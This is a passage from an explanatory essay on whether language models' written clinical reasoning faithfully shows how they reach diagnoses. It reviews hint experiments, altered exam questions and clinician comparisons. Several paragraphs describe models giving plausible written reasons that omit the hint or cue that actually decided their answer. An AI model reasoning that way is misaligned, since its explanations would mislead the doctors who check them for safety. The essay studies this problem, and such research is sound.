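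Such explanations can easily convince a patient. In another part of the study, five physicians found clear differences in quality between the three models' answers to real patients' questions, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

These tests used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a consultation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field. It found no clinical study that compared a model's internal activity with its written reasoning, and recommends extending experiments like Afolabi's to written differential diagnoses.

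Researchers who study language models in general don't agree on what an unmentioned hint shows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is possible if the written steps contributed to the answer and the explanation is only incomplete. Whether an explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete matters little to a doctor when the missing part is what made the diagnosis wrong.

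### What a doctor can check in a trace

Some researchers think models reproduce clinical reasoning well enough for doctors to check it. The R-IDEA scores support this view, but the intensive-care experiment supports it more strongly, because the estimates moved in the right direction and moved further when the evidence was stronger. GPT-5 also resisted bad advice better when it reasoned for longer. This suggests that the written reasoning contributes to the answer, although the extra computation could help even if the text describes it badly.

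Others think that models match symptoms to diagnoses by association and then write plausible reasons. Suhana Bedi and colleagues took exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have noticed that it was missing from the options. Instead, accuracy fell, sometimes by more than half, according to *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025). The altered questions are also harder, because they require rejecting every other option, so some of the drop would probably occur in people too. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) compared models with physicians on problems designed so that the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The o1 and Gemini models tested, which are now almost two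 years old, did much worse than the physicians and were overconfident.

Relying on association doesn't by itself make a model unlike a doctor, since experienced physicians also rely on pattern recognition. A more serious criticism is that the model's written reasons can omit what decided its answer. The hint experiment supports this directly, and no evidence against it is as direct. R-IDEA scores only show that the reasons look good to physicians, which we would expect whether or not they omit what decided the answer.

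A doctor can use a trace to find mistakes but not to rule them out. If the trace describes a patient's swollen leg as normal, that is a real error, whether or not it affected the diagnosis. But even if every line looks right, the model may have taken its diagnosis from a remark in the referral letter instead. The same limit applies to MEDDxAgent's log.

### Whether models should reason like clinicians

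A practical reason to have models set out their work in the stages doctors know is that a physician can quickly see whether a dangerous disease is missing from a differential, or whether the model has ignored a test result. Physicians can make these checks even if the model does not reach its diagnosis the way a doctor would. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) addresses reasoning as the model expresses it.

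Copying doctors' judgements is harder to justify. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared models' estimates of disease probabilities with those of 553 clinicians on five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models', so it isn't obvious which clinician a model should imitate. In a case of possible cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), o1-preview's estimates after a test result were substantially closer to the reference values than the clinicians'.

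The better standard for each step is therefore the finding's likelihood ratio, measured in patients whose final diagnosis is known. Often nobody has collected such data, and expert panels are still needed. Where the data exist, agreement with doctors can be the wrong target, because a model trained to agree with them could also learn to adjust its estimates too little.
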